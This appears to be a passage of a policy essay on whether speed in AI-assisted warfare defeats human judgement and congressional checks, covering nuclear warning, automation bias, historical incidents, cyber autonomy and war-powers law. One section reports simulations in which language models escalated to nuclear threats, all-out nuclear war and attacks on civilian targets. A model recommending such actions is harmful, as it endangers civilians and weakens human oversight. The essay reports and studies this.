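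**Two-person rules** prevent one person from acting alone. At least two authorised people must be present for work on American nuclear weapons, and two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, but the president can order a launch alone. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not. A second approval is easy to add to conventional and cyber operations, but it only works if the second person is willing to disagree, and it takes time. If 20 people had to meet the army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, requiring two of them to agree on each one would halve the time each person has per decision, from 72 seconds to 36.

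Independent sensors were the most useful safeguard in the American false alarms. They also work well in air defence, where heat and radar can both reveal a missile. They help less with identifying a target, because images from two satellites can show the same building shape without showing that the building is a school. In cyber operations, apparently separate records may come from the same compromised network, so investigators need to trace each one to its source.

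**Forces that can survive a first strike** create more time than any of these, because they remove the need to answer at once. Soviet planners expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Wright calculated in 2015 that if Russia destroyed every American land-based missile, the United States would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines. Wright therefore wants to abandon the option of launching on warning. Chambers and colleagues want to keep it, because an attacker who might face an immediate response has more reason to hesitate. Wright has the better argument as long as submarines remain hard to find and can still receive orders, because an attacker would face a devastating response either way.

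The same principle applies outside nuclear war. A country that disperses its aircraft and protects its command posts can wait for better information before retaliating, and so can a government that keeps backups of its important computer systems. But being able to survive an attack doesn't allow more time for the first defensive act. A ship must shoot at an incoming missile before it hits, and a network must block an intruder quickly. Those acts may have to be automatic, but people can take longer to decide whether to strike back.

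### AI in warning and planning

The major nuclear powers broadly agree that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have not ruled out using AI to recognise missile launches, spot preparations for them or suggest responses, according to Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*.

The main argument for using AI is that it would make fewer mistakes and work faster, leaving more of the half-hour for people. If assessment and briefing take four of the ten minutes in the timetable above, and software cuts this to one, the president would have nine minutes to decide instead of six.

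Amoroso and colleagues reply that people would need extra time to check the software's answer. If the check took three minutes, the gain would disappear. Skipping it would be dangerous, because even a very accurate system makes occasional mistakes. American officers held 3,850 conferences in the 18 months before July 1980. A system that wrongly reported an attack in one of every 1,000 such cases would have produced about four false alarms in that period, when there were no real attacks. AI can also fail on images that a person would read correctly, and its reasoning is often hard to inspect.

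The record of false alarms supports this objection. In June 1980 the numbers were so erratic that officers soon distrusted them, but an AI system could make a mistake and still produce a plausible picture of an attack. The 2023 reconstruction raises the possibility that officers would call NORAD about such a picture and find that nobody there knew how the software had produced it. The 1979 alarm was plausible even without AI, and the radars helped to show that it was false. If one AI model combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, officers could lose that independent check, so they should still be able to see what each sensor reports.

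AI looks more promising before a launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend better warning of an enemy's preparations, which could give leaders hours or days instead of minutes. AI is good at searching large amounts of satellite imagery for signs of these preparations, and analysts would have time to check the results. But leaders who can see an enemy moving its missile launchers out of their bases may want to destroy them before losing track of them. An enemy that expects this has a reason to move or fire them sooner.

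By 2019 the American military was developing a planning tool to show a president the situation more clearly than a telephone briefing can. A good display could save time without recommending anything. If the software also ranked the options, a president with six minutes to decide would have little chance to ask what it had left out.

The risk may also come from a conventional war. Most analysts now see miscalculation or escalation in such a war as a greater danger than a surprise attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Akita (2026), in *How AI speeds "kill chain" in US attacks on Iran*, reports experts' fears that AI could make misunderstandings escalate almost instantly, and cites a King's College London simulation in which AI systems playing national leaders often escalated. Chambers and colleagues also warn that conventional fighting may damage or destroy the sensors that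 give warning of a nuclear attack. The faster an AI-assisted campaign hits radars and command posts, the sooner a nuclear-armed opponent could lose the second source it needs to recognise a false alarm.

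## Does a person with seconds to decide still exercise judgement?

A person with only seconds to decide can exercise some judgement, but can rarely check more than what is already on the screen. This matters because an attack may be over before a parliament or court hears of it, leaving the officer who approves it as the last person able to stop it. Experiments on how people take advice from machines, and a few disastrous military decisions, give some idea of how much protection that officer provides.

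### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, for example by approving an attack on a lorry that software has mislabelled as a missile launcher, and errors of omission when they do nothing because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Telling officers to be sceptical of software may reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion.

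### The West Point experiment

There is little direct evidence from soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

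Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds, and the last five were harder. In most rounds, after they answered, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it. Some recommendations, chosen at random, were wrong.

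In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets made this mistake an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

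Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, about the total number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44 per cent of them). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. If so, these rates overstate how often people rejected good advice.

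The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested, while the public responded almost the same way in both cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, since West Point teaches its students about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. But they did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft against the public's 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, so it remains unclear why the cadets were less susceptible to it.

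The experiment also cannot show how much the time limit mattered, because every round with advice had one. Recognising three shapes with a guide available is easier than working out who is inside a building. None of the participants was under fire or had already made around two hundred decisions that shift.

### Earlier research on time and trust

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The rare mistakes of a more reliable system may therefore be harder to catch. Horowitz and Kahn analysed the full nine-country survey in 2024 and found that people with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much.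 The bias levelled off among people who knew the most.

Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that it does, citing the engineer Mary Cummings's 2004 work on decisions made with automated aids. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the evidence as mixed. In a 2008 study, people relied more on automation when short of time, but in a 2022 study they relied on it less. Both results are plausible, since a hurried person may accept the machine's answer or stick with a first impression, in either case without checking the evidence.

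Laboratory studies of driving, cited in ARI, give a rough idea of the minimum time people need to understand a situation. Drivers who had less than about three seconds to look at the traffic around an automated car understood very little of it, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. But a driver can learn most of what matters by looking at the road, whereas looking longer at an image may not reveal how people use a building.

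### Lavender, the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts from six intelligence officers about Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the magazine, the army had checked a sample of Lavender's identifications, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then approved the software for widespread use.

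The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the attacks reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. No public record establishes how long the reviews took. More time would have helped only if officers had used it to examine the evidence that a person belonged to an armed group. If their task was only to confirm that the target was male, officers would have missed the same mistakes even with two minutes for each review.

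Will Rogers, the captain of the USS Vincennes, had longer to decide. On 3 July 1988, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, he learned that an aircraft was approaching. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of it as a possible threat. Crew members had told him that the aircraft was descending and sending a military identification signal, but the ship's own data showed that it was climbing and sending a civilian one.

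Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion, because the crew replaced correct information from the Aegis system with their own wrong judgement. A few more minutes might have let someone compare the spoken reports with the display. But Rogers could not wait indefinitely, since a real attacker would have been getting closer. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, tracked the same aircraft and decided it was not a threat. He was not in a gun battle, which suggests that stress and expectation mattered at least as much as the time available.

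During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile. ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds, citing a study by John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army. But the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is the clearest case in which waiting might have saved lives.

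The army then ordered Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a deliberate step before a missile could fire. On 2 April an officer ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation. The system was in automatic mode and fired, destroying a US Navy fighter and killing its pilot. Hawley concluded that the officer either did not know the order would have this result or had forgotten it in the heat of the moment. More time would not have helped someone who did not realise he was deciding to fire, but training or a clearer control might have.

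### When the adviser is a language model

The older Patriot and Aegis systems followed fixed rules, whereas a language model can suggest a whole course of action and give persuasive reasons for it. An officer with little time has less chance to question those reasons, so it matters what models tend to recommend in a crisis, which researchers have tested in simulations.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action that did not have to match it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, appeared in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's announcement, *King's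 study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear threats. No model chose even a minimal concession, including when it was losing.

Nine of the games had no explicit deadline and twelve did. The difference was greatest for GPT-5.2:

| GPT-5.2's behaviour | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest escalation in each game, on a scale up to 1,000 | 175 (nuclear posturing) | 900 (beyond the threshold for threatening all-out nuclear attack) |
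| Games in which it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Games won against other models | 0% | 75% |

Claude's typical peak escalation level was about 850 with or without a deadline. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level that a random accident built into the game raised to the maximum.

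These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think, so the results don't show what happens when a model or a person must answer in ten seconds. They do show that a model that seems restrained in one test may recommend a very different action when told that time is running out. This finding is tentative, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. The rules may also have encouraged gambling, since a side that was behind on the last turn would lose anyway.

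In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of such games explains much of the escalation. In their own crisis game, models that set their own goals avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The analysts ran only three versions of the game, a few times each, and the models could write any move instead of picking from a menu. Their explanation fits Payne's deadline results quite well, because a deadline also makes winning more urgent.

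Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of responses to crises, and put every question to each model five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers about escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer in a hurry may see only one answer and miss the inconsistency that asking again could reveal.

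Small changes to a question can also change a model's advice. When Jensen and colleagues added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in an identical simulated crisis and changed only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In conventional targeting, the choice of model affects how much civilian harm the advice would cause. Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with three older models in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. All three attacked civilian targets, but one did so almost four times as often as another.

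These simulations don't predict what a government would do, because they had no allies who objected, no generals who asked for better intelligence and no leaders who feared for their families. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and League and Dawson point out that two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so there is no real case to check the models against. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a 2024 simulation of a US–China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. This is evidence about the advice a government might receive, but it doesn't show whether its leaders would follow that advice.

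### The lawyers and officials who might object

A military lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision, on whether the target is a lawful military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether the attackers could do more to reduce that harm. If the target was chosen days ahead, the lawyer can ask for more intelligence or suggest striking at night when a building is empty, but if it appears suddenly, the aircraft may already be overhead, leaving little time for either.

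The US Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour would make this review hard to keep. If only one decision in ten needed a lawyer and each review took five minutes, more than eight lawyers would have to work without a break. A headquarters with two or three would have to shorten the reviews, limit them to the hardest cases or approve whole categories of target in advance.

Civilian officials need even more time, because they usually work in other departments and have to settle disagreements among themselves. In 2011 the Libya campaign had lasted for weeks, which gave the Office of Legal Counsel time to tell President Obama that it disagreed with the State Department's view of the campaign. He had to hear this advice before he rejected it. Officials may also be unable to use all the time they have. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start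 a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

Leaders can also remove these checks when there is plenty of time. Under President Obama's 2013 rules, lawyers and senior officials from several departments reviewed proposed strikes on terrorism suspects outside war zones. President Trump's 2017 rules dropped most of that high-level review for individual strikes. In February 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the army and air force, saying he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. Faster targeting gives leaders another reason to leave out lawyers and senior officials, though neither of these decisions had anything to do with AI.

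### Control through command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the military researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) prefer to hold commanders responsible for the decisions they make before a strike. They think it is a mistake to look for human judgement mainly in the approval of each strike, and argue that the popular standard of "meaningful human control" assumes that people will closely manage machines with little autonomy.

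One proposed model is mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian army practice. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves subordinates to work out the details. With an autonomous weapon, the commander would be delegating in advance, but would also have to monitor what happens and change the instructions if necessary.

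This describes air defence better than the idea that someone deliberates over every shot, because before any missile appears, a crew can decide whether to switch on the automatic mode. The dispute over Lavender also supports the argument. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision was how much confidence commanders required before an attack. A more careful officer at the end of the process could have caught some mistakes but not changed that policy.

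Mission command, however, depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of the mission. A lieutenant who arrives at a supposed command post and finds a clinic can recognise that the order no longer makes sense, but software may continue to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this objection, answering "yes and no" when they consider whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. The second Patriot accident shows that commanders can also misunderstand the machine. The army had set a sensible limit in advance by keeping launchers on standby, but it failed because an officer did not realise what switching them to "ready" would do.

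Command decisions are therefore a good substitute for individual approval when a weapon faces a narrow, predictable threat and nobody could react in time, but a poor one when the targets are people or buildings whose status can change and waiting a few minutes would do little harm. Even then, the earlier decisions deserve at least as much scrutiny as the final approval. A commander who accepts a system that is wrong one time in ten, and uses it to choose 1,000 people, should expect about 100 of them to be the wrong people. Lawyers and civilian officials could spend a week examining that decision before the first attack.

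## When does speed defeat a timed check, and when is something else to blame?

A check can stop a military action only if people outside the executive learn of it, make up their minds and give their decision legal force before it is too late. In symbols, the condition is:

**N + D + E < T**

N is the time it takes to notify the people who could object. D is the time they need to deliberate, and E is the time they need to give their decision legal effect. T is the time until nobody can undo the action. All four start when the executive decides to act.

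This is a simplification, and no court or statute uses it. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the action, because legislators with plenty of time may approve of it or prefer not to vote. Many actions are also only partly irreversible. Nobody can undo the first ten days of a bombing campaign, but a vote on day 10 could stop it from continuing.

Imagining the same action taking a month longer, with the law and the politics unchanged, helps show whether speed caused a check to fail. If the check would have worked with the extra month, speed was to blame.

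### Five worked cases

| Case | T | N | D | E | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-night air strike | 18 hours | Up to 66 hours | At least a day for a vote | Two-thirds majorities needed after a veto | N first, then D and E |
| War lasting months (Iran, 2026) | About 270 days so far | 2 days | 113 days | Two-thirds majorities needed after a veto | E |
| Covert operation (arms sales to Iran, 1986) | 290 days | 299 days | Began too late | Began too late | N |
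| Automated cyber response | 1 second | Up to 48 hours | Hours at least | Hours at least | N, D and E |
| Nuclear launch on warning | 6 minutes | Zero at best | At least a day for a vote | No power to overrule the order | D and E |

In the air strike, the bombers need 18 hours to reach their target, about half of the 37-hour round trip that B-2s flew to Iran. The president's report is due 48 hours after the attack, or 66 hours after the order. If the president called congressional leaders within an hour of the order, they would have 17 hours to object. That is long enough to change the president's mind, and one message can recall the bombers. But it is too short for a binding vote, since Congress took a day to declare war on Japan in 1941, when it had no veto to overcome. A short strike therefore leaves no time for a vote, but a failure to consult would be the president's choice.

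The Iran war had lasted about 270 days by late November 2026. Congress received the president's report after two days, and both chambers had voted against the war by day 115, but the war continued for more than five months after that. Another month to deliberate would have made no difference. The votes didn't end the war because the resolution probably wasn't binding and neither chamber came close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Just Security argues that the resolution still has legal weight, citing Justice Robert Jackson's Supreme Court opinion that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. The argument may help someone who sues, but it gave Congress no immediate way to stop the bombing.

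In the covert case, a Lebanese newspaper exposed the arms sales 290 days after President Reagan signed the January 1986 finding, and he briefed congressional leaders nine days later. Congress had taken roughly 210 days to get from President Ford's finding on Angola to a law cutting off the money. If Reagan had given notice promptly, there would have been time for even a check as slow as legislation. A slower operation would probably have delayed notice further, because he was waiting for kidnappers to release their hostages.

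In the cyber case, suppose an automated system detects an attack and strikes back within one second. The Pentagon has 48 hours to notify Congress, so legislators might not hear of the strike until two days later. Better communications would not help, because even the system's operator has no time to think. Legislators could only decide beforehand what the system may do. If they learned of its rules 90 days before anyone switched it on, they would have that long to object.

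A nuclear launch on warning leaves almost as little time for consultation. If the eight congressional leaders were already on the emergency call when the president had six minutes left, each could speak for 45 seconds, with no time for the president to speak. A planned first strike could leave time for a vote, but no law specifically requires one.

### Six ways AI could make things worse

| Mechanism | Effect on the condition | Evidence so far |
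|---|---|---|
| The action ends before notice arrives | Shortens T | Observed, mostly without AI |
| Someone authorises the action in advance | Moves the real decision to an earlier date | Observed with military officers, predicted for machines that start wars |
| Defence officials and engineers gain power over diplomats and lawyers | Removes people who could object early | Partly observed for defence officials, mostly predicted for engineers |
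| Automated exchanges start a war | Shortens T to seconds or less | Predicted |
| Low casualties support a claim of no "hostilities" | Keeps the 60-day clock from starting | Observed with aircraft and drones that people control |
| AI makes secret decisions harder to understand | Lengthens D | Secrecy observed, AI's added effect mostly predicted |

The best evidence that speed defeats a timed check comes from operations that end before notice arrives, such as the 30 rescues and responses to threats that were over within a day or two. AI could make such operations more common by helping forces find targets and plan raids sooner. Ravert lists two obstacles besides speed to checking drone and cyber operations: most fall below the legal threshold for war, and several committees share the oversight. Slowing these operations down would not remove either obstacle.

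### Cyber operations without a human decision

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has written the most developed account of how automation could weaken democratic control of force. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020) begins with defence. Attacks on computer networks can move faster than people can react, so armed forces have to automate at least part of their response. A Pentagon tool called Tutelage, for example, was already inspecting three million data packets per second.

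Deeks sees little problem for Congress when such a tool only blocks intruders inside its owner's network, since a president is allowed to repel attacks. The difficulty begins when a system does damage inside someone else's network, because Congress then has no chance to discuss the particular operation, and the 48-hour notice may arrive after the two sides have escalated.

An automated counterattack could also hit the wrong target. Attackers often send their traffic through computers in other countries, so a system that strikes back at the apparent source may damage an uninvolved country, which might then retaliate. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, accepted that the United States might need automated counterattacks but warned that one could accidentally crash an airliner.

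For such an exchange to start a war that nobody chose, several things would have to be true:

- Governments let their systems act outside their own networks without asking a person.
- The damage is serious enough for the victim to treat it as an armed attack.
- The victim responds with force before anyone has worked out what happened.
- Neither side has built in a limit that stops the exchange.

Deeks thought it "far from clear" that countries such as the United States would give up meaningful control, and in 2020 she wrote that fully autonomous offensive systems might still be speculative. The technical doubt has since weakened. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, a summary of her 2025 book, she describes cyber operations as increasingly driven by AI. Governments still decide whether to let these systems attack without approval.

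Other scholars think the danger of cyber escalation is exaggerated. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan point out that there has been little of it, perhaps because countries that want to retaliate lack a suitable tool, don't know of a weakness in the right network, or have leaders who hesitate. Deeks replies that autonomous systems could find weaknesses much faster and behave unpredictably when they interact. Governments would also find it harder to signal their intentions, and a third country could deliberately set two rivals' systems against each other. She is right that operations run by people are a poor guide to automated ones. But there is no public record of a war that began this way, so her argument rests on how the systems might behave.

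A similar accident could happen with physical weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) discusses a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian soldiers patrol their border with armed robots. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the Russian robot reacts to the shot. Two human patrols might also have started shooting, but one of the soldiers could have seen the man fall.

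Explaining afterwards that an AI system attacked by accident may not excuse the state that used it. In a policy brief for an Australian research project, collected in Erskine (2025), *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Deeks warns that an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. She also expects that international law would usually treat a mistaken attack by an AI system as wrongful, unless the state had made an honest and reasonable mistake.

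However, the law professor Matthew Waxman argues in the Hoover Institution's *Cyberattacks and the Constitution* that cyberattacks alone rarely involve the constitutional war powers and usually fall under other powers, such as those over intelligence and foreign affairs. This gives presidents considerable freedom, but it also gives Congress a strong basis for regulating cyberattacks by statute. If Waxman is right, Congress can set rules for automated cyber tools without first winning the argument over who may start a war.

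### Delegating the decision to start a war

Delegating decisions in advance avoids the shortage of time, but it creates a constitutional problem because the Constitution assigns certain decisions to particular people. Congress can delegate to the president, who can delegate to officers, who may eventually rely on machines.

Congress has long delegated its war powers. *Delegating War Powers* (2024) points out that every major American war of the previous 60 years rested on a law letting the president use force, and it treats Congress's power to pass such laws as the central constitutional question in practice. The 2026 Iran war has since broken that pattern, because no such law authorized it.

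In 2018 Congress passed a narrow authorisation of this kind for cyber operations. The defence secretary may respond in foreign networks if the president and the secretary find that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks. Deeks notes that this wording could restrict automation, because someone must first identify the attacker. It could also encourage another country to make its attack look like the work of one of the four. And a president could ignore the limits by claiming independent constitutional authority.

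President Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, and later presidents let the armed forces conduct some offensive cyber operations without presidential approval, according to UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. Ingber writes in the Yale Law Journal Forum that President Trump delegated more power to lower-level officials and military officers in his first term. She also observes that politicians rarely gain from reining in the Pentagon, which helps explain why Congress doesn't object more often.

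Corn (2021), in *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology*, argues for delegation under the heading "Decisions delayed are decisions denied". A cyber operation may depend on a weakness that the enemy will soon repair, so an approval that takes weeks can amount to a refusal. This problem is real, and the Obama administration's approval process for cyber operations suffered from delays and infighting.

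Deeks describes the drawbacks of delegation in *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*. The public may not know whom to hold responsible. The person with the delegated authority may misread the president's wishes or know less about the wider diplomatic situation. If the authority goes to someone below the defence secretary, control also moves from civilians to the military. Many of these delegations are secret, and Deeks found that Congress, and even presidents, do not always know which ones exist.

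In *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, Deeks extends the argument to AI. A government might let its nuclear command system decide when to launch in response to an apparent attack. It might also hide software in an enemy's network and let an automated system trigger it to cause physical damage if the enemy attacks. Deeks thinks this could amount to delegating the decision to start a war, so governments should check whether their own laws permit it.

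That conclusion assumes that a machine can receive authority roughly as an officer can. One could instead see the machine as a weapon, like a naval mine, in which case the person who switched it on made the decision. The comparison works well for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles, but less well for one that has to judge whether an attack is under way and how severely to respond, because a president would otherwise make those judgements.

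Deeks also assumes that future threats will make governments feel they have no time for a human decision. This is already true of missile defence but much less convincing for retaliation, because a country whose forces can survive an attack can wait before striking back.

People also disagree about how good these systems will become. Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that one professor doubted AI would be more accurate than human judgement, while another expected it to outperform people across a wide range of tasks. Deeks's policy brief advises governments not to replace people with less accurate machines. But accuracy does not determine who has legal authority. If the power to start an offensive war belongs to Congress, a president cannot give it to a general or a machine, even one that would use it wisely.

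Advance delegation does not have to defeat oversight. A president who plans to authorise automatic cyber retaliation next year has months to tell Congress. The main danger is that nobody outside the executive learns of the delegation until someone has used it. Congress struggled for months to see the classified memorandum that sets out how officials approve offensive cyber operations, and the speed of those operations is unlikely to have caused the delay.

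### Diplomats, lawyers and engineers

A president often hears objections from other departments long before Congress gets involved. Lawfare's *Trump’s Secret Order on Pulling the Cyber Trigger* describes the benefits of having several departments review a cyber operation, since together they can consider its diplomatic, legal and intelligence consequences as well as its military value. These reviews may improve decisions, but they take time. When the White House considered giving the State Department a greater say, Representative Mike Gallagher objected that this would slow the military's response, according to SC Media's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized*.

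The government had delegated these powers to the Pentagon to speed up cyber operations, not because AI had taken over the decisions. So this part of the shift has already begun, and AI may strengthen it. Deeks expects the military to gain influence because it builds and runs the automated systems, while other departments may not understand them well enough to question them.

She also gives a good reason why the opposite could happen. Programmers have to write an automated system's rules before anyone uses it, which gives diplomats and lawyers from other departments time to help. In a conventional war, they would rarely have a say in a commander's battlefield decisions. Automation could therefore reduce or increase civilian influence, depending on whether the president and Congress insist on including diplomats and lawyers in the design.

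Influence may also move from lawyers to engineers. In *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her book published by the Miller Center, Deeks argues that engineers build value judgements into a system when they decide which outcomes it should favour. A lawyer can ask a commander why a target seemed important, but may not be able to find out how a model weighed the evidence. Many government officials freely admitted to staff of a national commission on AI that they didn't understand basic AI concepts. This lack of knowledge is well documented, but there is much less evidence that engineers have already changed decisions about whether to use force.

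### Few casualties, no "hostilities"

*Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) traces how distance from danger has helped presidents argue that they don't need Congress's approval. In Libya in 2011, drones carried out 145 strikes, almost half of the American total. Besides denying that there were "hostilities", the Obama administration argued that the operation was not a "war" under the Constitution, partly because the risk to American forces was low. Its lawyers maintained that a "war" in this sense usually requires long and substantial fighting that puts American troops at significant risk.

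The chapter adds that private contractors make a war look smaller, because official casualty figures leave them out. A single 24-hour patrol by an armed Predator or Reaper drone could need up to 350 people, many of them contractors. An "unmanned" operation may therefore involve a lot of people Congress and the public rarely hear about.

This mechanism is real, but it doesn't depend on AI or even on armed drones. Air superiority was enough to prevent any American combat deaths in Kosovo in 1999, even though drones only gathered information and pilots dropped the bombs. If weapons become more autonomous, the argument could also apply to fighting on the ground or at sea, where keeping casualties low has been harder.

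The boat strikes show how long such a claim can last. In September 2026, a year after the first strike, four senior House Democrats introduced another resolution to end them, according to *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026). A year is six times the 60-day limit, and slower strikes would not have changed the administration's argument.

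Presidents can also avoid the clock by arguing that their action is defensive, an argument that doesn't depend on low casualties. A 1980 opinion from government lawyers suggested that strictly defensive action might not count as "introducing" forces into hostilities. The Biden administration used this theory in its campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* records that Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, thought the theory fitted neither the law nor the facts.

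### The "double black box"

Deeks calls national security decisions a black box because secrecy hides them from the public, and often from Congress and the courts. Many AI systems are black boxes too, because even their programmers cannot fully explain how the systems reach a particular answer. When officials use AI in secret decisions, an overseer with the right security clearance may be able to read the file and still not learn why the system recommended an attack.

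Opacity slows deliberation. Suppose a committee needs three months to understand how a targeting model works. The Pentagon wants to install new commercial models within 30 days of their release, so it could replace the model three times before the committee finished.

The argument assumes that overseers would understand decisions better if people made them without AI, which is sometimes doubtful. Congress took eight years to learn of the counterterrorism programme that the CIA disclosed in 2009, and no algorithm caused the delay. Human officials can also forget or misstate their reasons. Deeks herself suggests that a transparent algorithm might be easier to audit than a person. A system that recorded its data, its recommendation and the officer's response could leave better evidence than a hurried conversation, if the government kept the records and let overseers see them.

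An agency can misunderstand the complex software it runs. In 2013 the director of national intelligence said that the National Security Agency had given a surveillance court inaccurate descriptions of how it collected telephone records, partly because different parts of the agency did not share an understanding of how the system worked. This supports Deeks's concern about technical complexity, although the case did not involve AI decisions about using force.

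Another problem is working out who is responsible. If a secret strike kills the wrong people, outsiders may not know which agency carried it out. If the agency used AI, responsibility may also lie with the software company, the people who supplied the data and the officers who relied on the result. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". A government could reduce it by accepting responsibility in advance, as Volvo did for accidents involving its self-driving cars, but that would not help investigators find out what went wrong.

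Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, points out that existing notice rules assume officials can identify a separate action to report, whereas command software may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. The 38-day bombing campaign in Iran hit more than 13,000 targets, so a notice for each one would have meant about 340 a day. Patel also doubts that Congress will scrutinize these systems closely, because both parties see AI as essential to competition with China. In November 2026, eight months after the war began, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for legislators to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and civilian protection.

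### The case that speed is not the main cause

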